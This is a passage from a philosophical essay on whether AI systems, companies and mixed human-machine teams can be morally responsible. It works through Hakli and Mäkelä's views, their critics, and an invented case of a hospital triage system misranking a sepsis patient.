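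Two years later, Gudmunsen, in *Designing responsible agents*, argued against Hakli and Mäkelä that designed agents can be responsible on every mainstream theory of responsibility. How hard it would be to build one depends on the theory. If Frankfurt is right, the engineers only have to give the robot the right psychology. If manipulation is a problem because it overrides values that people already have, the engineers must also avoid interfering with the robot later. If the makers' influence is itself the problem, they have to design the robot in a way that leaves enough of its behaviour open, which could be very difficult.

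Hakli and Mäkelä say cautiously that having all the capacities "may not be enough" for responsibility, and Gudmunsen can agree with that. But they also make the stronger claim that robots can't be responsible because other agents designed their characters. To support it, they need a theory on which designing an agent from scratch undermines responsibility as much as brainwashing an existing one does, and the best-known philosophers who think that history matters to responsibility don't offer one.

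### Other lessons from the comparison with groups

The computer scientist Simon Courtenage (2023), in *Intelligent machines, collectives, and moral responsibility*, agrees with Hakli and Mäkelä that a machine's design works like hidden manipulation. The design limits what the machine can do and also fixes the beliefs and desires from which it chooses. Founders design companies too, but Courtenage thinks companies can be responsible because their members have wills of their own that the design doesn't control. For example, a board that cares about the environment can rewrite the company's articles, whatever the founders wanted.

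Mäkelä starts from the same fact, that the members are in control, and concludes that the company is not responsible. Courtenage's argument requires the members' free will to be partly the company's own, which Mäkelä disputes. If the directors changed the company's policy because of their personal convictions, it seems more natural to credit the directors than the company.

A machine has no members to free it from its design. Courtenage argues that randomness could not free it either, because a machine that acts on the roll of a die does so because its designers programmed it to. A person who acts on the roll of a die has at least chosen to use one. On this argument, being able to rewrite its own code doesn't help the machine, since it will judge any change by standards that come from its original design. This last point is too strong because it also applies to people, who have to judge their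 values by other values they already hold.

Courtenage allows one possible exception. Suppose that engineers tell a robot only to make people happy by being happy itself, and leave it to learn how from the happy people it meets. The engineers' influence might then be too weak to excuse what the robot does. Courtenage doesn't say how weak it would have to be, but if influence comes in degrees, having a designer isn't enough by itself to excuse a robot.

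List's *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* uses the comparison to reach the opposite conclusion from Hakli and Mäkelä, and mentions their position as contrary to his own. List thinks well-organized companies can be responsible, and that one can even regard a company as a kind of artificial intelligence that runs on people instead of electronics. If so, there is no reason in principle why a machine couldn't be responsible too. It would have to meet much the same conditions on moral judgment, knowledge and control that Pettit sets for companies. List did not think any system in 2021 came close to meeting them.

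Mäkelä's argument about companies did not carry over to robots because robots can act without people. List thinks this same ability means that a robot could become even more independent of human beings than a company is. He compares a robot's designers to parents, who greatly influence how their children turn out but are not normally responsible for what those children do as adults.

List's conditions don't mention history, and Beth appears to meet all of them. She can tell right from wrong, knows what she is doing, and can choose what to do. List does say that brainwashed people may not be responsible, but his reason is that they lack information, and the dean's brainwashers left Beth as well informed as Ann. He must therefore either add a condition about history or say that Beth is responsible for what she does now. The second option isn't absurd, particularly if she starts to treat her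 students badly. However, List's comparison won't persuade Mäkelä, because it assumes that companies can be responsible.

The two sides are closer in practice than this suggests. According to an announcement by FCAI, the Finnish Center for Artificial Intelligence, Hakli argued in a talk based on the 2019 paper that AI research can be responsible but AI agents cannot. List wants regulators to let autonomous systems make high-stakes decisions only if the systems, or at least their legal representatives, are fit to bear responsibility for what the systems do. If Hakli and Mäkelä are right, only the representatives can ever meet that condition.

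## A team of people and machines, and the organization that deploys it

Machines that make important decisions usually work inside organizations, alongside people who can check at least some of what they do. Suppose a hospital buys an AI system that ranks the patients in its emergency department by how urgently they need a doctor. A nurse enters each patient's symptoms and measurements, and the doctors see patients in the order the system gives unless somebody changes it. A young woman arrives in the early stages of sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, and the system ranks her near the bottom. The nurse thinks she looks sicker than her ranking suggests but doesn't change it. By the time a doctor sees her, her kidneys are failing.

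If Mäkelä is right about companies and robots, it would be unfair to blame either the hospital or the system in its own right. But the staff and the system produced the result together, and some philosophers think a team like this can be to blame even if the machine alone can't be.

### Whether a machine can bear part of the blame

The philosopher Christian Neuhäuser doubts that robots can be responsible by themselves, but he thinks they can belong to groups that are responsible. Hakli and Mäkelä describe his proposal in *Moral Responsibility of Robots and Hybrid Agents*. In his view, people and machines that act together can form a hybrid agent, a group that can be regarded as a single agent and meets the conditions of moral agency. The machines are relatively autonomous parts of the group, so they carry some responsibility for their part in what it does. The ranking system would therefore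 share the blame for the woman's injury, because it contributed the bad ranking.

Hakli and Mäkelä reply that if robots cannot be moral agents, they cannot be partly responsible either. This is plausible, because anything that bears part of the blame must be able to deserve blame. If a three-year-old helps an older brother push a vase off a table, the three-year-old doesn't deserve even part of the blame, and the brother doesn't deserve less because he had help.

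Hakli and Mäkelä defend this condition with their argument from a machine's history, which may not hold for every possible machine. For the hospital's system, they need only the much weaker claim that present AI systems are not moral agents. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (2023) argues that AI systems are not moral agents because they cannot choose not to act as they do, and most philosophers reach the same conclusion about present systems, though for various reasons.

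Hakli and Mäkelä also reject the idea that the group as a whole could be to blame even if the system bears no share of the blame. Kamil Mamak, a philosopher and lawyer in their research group, seems to read them as saying that a group can't be responsible unless every member could be a moral agent. His summary appears in Aarhus University's *Robots in Groups*, the programme of a workshop that Mäkelä and Hakli led in 2024. Taken strictly, this principle is too strong. It implies that a hospital could escape blame by getting a guard dog, which will seem odd to anyone who thinks a hospital can be to blame. Hakli and Mäkelä could answer that the dog isn't a member of the hospital, but then the ranking system needn't be a member either, and the hospital is the same group of people it was before it bought the system.

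### Three arguments for sharing responsibility

In *Bad Arguments for Responsibility Sharing* (2018), Hakli and Mäkelä identify three forms of argument for dividing responsibility between people and machines. They consider all three invalid, meaning that the conclusions don't follow from the premises.

According to the argument from gradual properties, autonomy, rationality and similar capacities come in degrees, and the ranking system has some of them to some degree, so it must be responsible to some degree. This doesn't follow if responsibility has a threshold, just as people gain the right to vote at a set age even though age comes in degrees. *AI-Extended Moral Agency?* (Telakivi, Kokkonen, Hakli and Mäkelä, 2025) points out that philosophers generally think responsible agency begins only above a certain threshold of maturity and control. We do blame teenagers a little, which suggests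 that the threshold is low or blurred, but somebody would still have to show that the ranking system is above it.

The argument from responsibility gaps begins with a harm for which no human being seems to deserve blame. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (2024) traces the usual version of the problem to Robert Sparrow. When an autonomous machine causes harm, we could blame its developers, its user or the machine itself, but there seems to be a reason to let each of them off. Some philosophers conclude that the machine must take at least some of the blame, since otherwise nobody is responsible. But wanting somebody to blame doesn't make anybody blameworthy, for example when lightning kills a relative. Mäkelä can make the same objection to collectivists who want to fill such gaps by blaming companies.

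The anthropologist F. Allan Hanson presents the argument from extended agency in *The anachronism of moral individualism and the responsibility of extended agency*. He proposes that the agent is often a larger whole with human and nonhuman parts, rather than an individual person, and that this whole should bear moral responsibility. On this view, the nurse, software and computer network together ranked the woman too low, and no part could have done it alone. That may well be the best explanation of what happened, but it doesn't follow that the whole deserves blame, any more than a drunk driver and his car jointly deserve it. Hanson can reach that conclusion by treating moral responsibility as a kind of causal responsibility, but Mäkelä's notion of moral responsibility is different.

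These replies show only that the three arguments fail, and there may be better ones.

### Blaming the group without blaming the machine

In *How to Hold Mixed Human-AI Groups Responsible*, the Oxford philosopher David Storrs-Fox defends blaming mixed groups without claiming that the machines in them deserve any blame. He thinks an agent can be culpable only if it has some grasp of moral matters, which dogs lack and current AI systems probably lack too. A company made up of people has this grasp through its members. When machines replace some of them, the remaining people can still provide it. But the group is culpable for a particular action only if it could apply its moral grasp to that action.

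On this view, the hospital may be to blame if the nurse had the time and authority to question the list. If the list went straight to the doctors and nobody was in a position to question it, the hospital might not be culpable for the ranking. It would be perverse if a hospital could avoid blame by removing people from its decisions, and Storrs-Fox wants regulators to ensure that people stay in the right places. One could also blame whoever removed them.

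Hakli and Mäkelä's conditional doesn't apply to this proposal, since Storrs-Fox gives the machine no share of the responsibility. Mäkelä has to rely on what he said about companies in 2007. If the hospital understands only through its nurses and managers that neglecting a patient is wrong, he will ask why we shouldn't simply blame them.

Storrs-Fox answers with the British infected blood scandal, in which the National Health Service gave contaminated blood products to thousands of patients despite a known risk. Many people contributed, but each may have contributed little, worked under pressure, or understood only part of what was going on. Storrs-Fox thinks only the group is fully culpable for a harm of that size. Mäkelä can partly reply by appealing to joint responsibility, since a small contribution needn't mean a small share of the blame. But this doesn't help with pressure and ignorance,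 which excuse people no matter how many of them there are. If everybody had a good partial excuse, Mäkelä has to say that there is less blame in total than the harm seems to call for. I don't think this is a disaster for him, because people are often less to blame than the size of the harm suggests, as when a signalman's moment of inattention kills fifty people.

Storrs-Fox also thinks we often can't treat the human members of a mixed group as a group agent of their own and blame that agent. The left-handed employees of a company don't normally have aims or perform actions as a group, and they wouldn't start to if machines replaced all the right-handed ones. This is a good objection to a collectivist who wants to leave the machines out. But Mäkelä needs only people who acted jointly, and the hospital's nurses and doctors plausibly did.

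### When the machine is part of the person

An AI-extender is an AI device that performs part of its user's own thinking and is not an independent agent. Telakivi and colleagues adopt a distinction between a collective agent, A+E, in which a person works with an autonomous machine, and an extended agent, A[E], in which the device is part of how the person thinks and acts. What an extended agent does isn't teamwork, so there is no partner who might share the blame, but the device can still affect whether the person is fit to be blamed.

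Their conditions for moral agency are close to the ones Mäkelä used before: free choice, moral deliberation, and the motivation and ability to act on it. One of their invented characters, Riku, cannot recognize other people's emotions. He often upsets people without noticing, so he doesn't consider what he should do about it. After he starts wearing a helmet that detects emotions from faces and voices, and learns to use its readings, he is responsible for how he treats people in situations where he used to be exempt.

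Reko is a busy father who meets all three conditions. He installs an assistant that plans his days, suggests replies to his messages and advises him which tasks to drop. After a while he feels that he is no longer in charge, because his choices come from the assistant. Telakivi and colleagues conclude that he has lost the capacity to choose freely and that it seems unfair to judge him as before, though much depends on whether he knew the risks when he installed the assistant.

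They are inclined to count the helmet as part of Riku, since it gives him a capacity that moral agency requires, but to count the assistant as something outside Reko that hinders him. On this view, whether a device is part of the person depends on how well it works. If the helmet wrongly classifies grief as boredom and Riku makes a joke at a funeral, it is hard to say whether the helmet has stopped being part of him. This may not matter much for blame, because Riku had no way of detecting the mistake, and that is an excuse whether or not the helmet is part of him.

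The hospital's system produces its ranking without the nurse, so the two look more like A+E than A[E]. But a nurse who has followed the ranking for years may become like Telakivi and colleagues' taxi driver, who navigates the city very well with an app and would be lost without it. If she can no longer tell by looking at a patient that something is wrong, that loss of skill is at least a partial excuse. Her excuse is better than Reko's because the hospital chose the system for her, whereas Reko chose his assistant himself.

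The 2024 workshop dealt with similar effects in teams. Mäkelä and Hakli argued there that smooth coordination depends on trust, because each member acts on beliefs about what the others believe and why they are taking part. They asked whether robots could be full participants in such coordination. They think a machine can at most be reliable, and that the moral side of trusting it concerns the people behind it. On this view, the nurse who trusts the list is trusting the supplier and the managers who bought it.

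Mamak accepted that only people are responsible for what mixed teams do, but asked how much we should blame them when a machine started or reinforced the bad decision. People who cooperate with robots may find it harder to judge a situation accurately, and Mamak thinks working as a team blurs responsibility further. In July 2025 Mamak, Mäkelä and Hakli gave a talk on criminal responsibility called "Guilty, but less", according to the Oxford Institute for Ethics in AI's *Artificial Intelligence and Collective Agency* (2025). If the nurse is less to blame because the system misled her, and the system can't be to blame, then the blame she is spared doesn't pass to anyone else.

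### Who answers for the harm

Every time Mäkelä rules out a machine or a group as morally responsible, he leaves more of the responsibility to people. When he and Hakli set up the problem in 2019, they admit that people may not be able to bear it. Learning systems can surprise even their programmers, and it can seem that no individual has the knowledge and control that responsibility requires, and that "there is no collection of human beings that would possess" them either. Hakli and Mäkelä don't adopt this as their conclusion. But it is awkward for Mäkelä in particular, because he has argued that several people are jointly responsible for harms that no single person controlled. They can't be jointly responsible if they lacked the knowledge and control even when taken together.

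In *Collective Responsibility and Artificial Intelligence*, the political philosopher Isaac Taylor (2022) examined whether existing models of collective responsibility could fill the responsibility gaps that AI creates, and found them of limited use. Some don't fit the cases, and where others may fit, the collective responsibility they provide doesn't remove what people find troubling about a gap. The patient's family may find little satisfaction in hearing that a loose collection of programmers, managers and nurses is responsible.

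In a reply to Taylor, Nathan Wood (2024) argues that, at least in the military, one or more people are almost always plainly responsible for the decision to deploy a weapon and everything that follows from it. "Everything" is too strong, since a careful decision can have results that nobody should have expected. But Wood is right to look at the earlier decision. People at the hospital needed to know only that the system might misjudge patients like the woman it misjudged, and they could have found that out. Seumas Miller, who joined Mäkelä in defending joint responsibility in 2005, makes this point about autonomous weapons in a paper for HCSS (2025), a security think tank in The Hague. He argues that commanders and politicians who used a weapon they knew or should have known was unpredictable are morally responsible for the unjust harm it does. Designers, manufacturers and operators who knew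 share that responsibility jointly.

Suppose, then, that the supplier had trained the system mostly on elderly patients and mentioned this on page 90 of the manual. The hospital's managers never tested it on their own patients, and they required nurses to write a report whenever they changed the list. In that case, many people are to blame. The ethicist Maximilian Kiener (2024), in *AI and Responsibility*, thinks this is the normal situation, and that AI involves an abundance of responsible people where others see a responsibility gap.

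Suppose instead that the supplier tested the system on patients of all ages, the hospital ran a careful trial for a year, and the woman had a combination of symptoms that nobody had seen before. I think Mäkelä should say that nobody is to blame, and that this is less alarming than it sounds. Conscientious doctors also miss things. *Find the Gap* describes a clinician who misses a diagnosis and can't say why, even in hindsight. The clinician may be blameless but still has to answer to the patient. For harms caused by AI, *Responsibility Gaps and Black Box Healthcare AI* proposes that the people involved take on responsibility together. They could agree before the system goes into use who will explain its mistakes and look after the people it harms. The family would then have somebody to talk to, even though nobody is to blame for an accident that nobody could have foreseen.

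Herman Veluwenkamp (2025), in *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be*, would split responsibility gaps into cases where it is hard to identify who is to blame and cases where the wrong people have control. The hospital could have both problems. An inquiry might need months to find out who knew about the elderly patients. The nurse can change the list but doesn't know when it is unreliable, and the engineers who do know are in another city. The second problem seems more urgent, since the hospital can fix it before anyone gets hurt.

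Giving the system a job title would not help. Miller (2025) argues in *Robots, institutional roles and joint action* that robots can perform tasks alongside people, such as lifting one end of a piano, but cannot hold institutional roles like that of nurse or police officer. Such roles come with rights and duties, many of them moral, and a robot can't have duties or justify its actions to a superior. Only its operators, designers and owners can be accountable for what it does. On this view, if the hospital replaced the nurse with the system, a machine would do some of the nurse's tasks and nobody would do the rest of the job. At the Aarhus workshop, the philosopher Tuomas Vesterinen similarly concluded that robots in mental health care can leave gaps in a whole organization, as well as between one robot and one patient, because they lack moral agency.

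Miller reaches a conclusion close to Mäkelä's by a different argument. He relies on what existing robots lack, including feelings, moral understanding and general intelligence, and leaves future ones aside. He describes machines that follow precise rules in narrow domains, which is already a poor description of today's general-purpose systems. Mäkelä wanted an argument that would still hold for newer models, but Miller's point about duties is probably enough for deciding whom to blame at a hospital this year.

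Mäkelä says less about organizations than one might expect from a critic of corporate responsibility. In the paper on AI-extenders, he and his colleagues write that when something goes wrong, the designer may be responsible, and in some circumstances the user, and that designers must think about who will use a device and where. From 2020 to 2024 his group also ran a project that studied real cases to find legitimate ways of dividing responsibility among those who develop and use AI, according to the University of Helsinki's *Funded RADAR projects*. None of this settles whether the company that sells a system or the hospital that deploys it is responsible.

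Others go further. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* counts institutions as moral agents, though only in a weak sense that reduces to their members' moral agency. Storrs-Fox would often require AI agents to act only as members of mixed groups, so that there is a group to hold responsible. In *Responsibility Gaps*, an overview of the debate, Da Silva (2024) quotes an account of a ferry disaster that collectivists find telling. The official inquiry found the company extremely sloppy, but the courts failed to identify individuals who were seriously enough at fault.

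Mäkelä's 2007 argument implies that we should keep looking for such individuals in the hospital and at the supplier. Inside the hospital, he can use the chain of responsibility he describes with Tuomela, in which each supervisor must respond when a subordinate fails. The chain does not extend to the supplier, because the hospital's managers cannot warn or dismiss its engineers. A nurse and a programmer who have never heard of each other also probably did not act jointly. The managers who signed the contract are the natural candidates for responsibility, since they could have refused to buy the system without seeing the test results.
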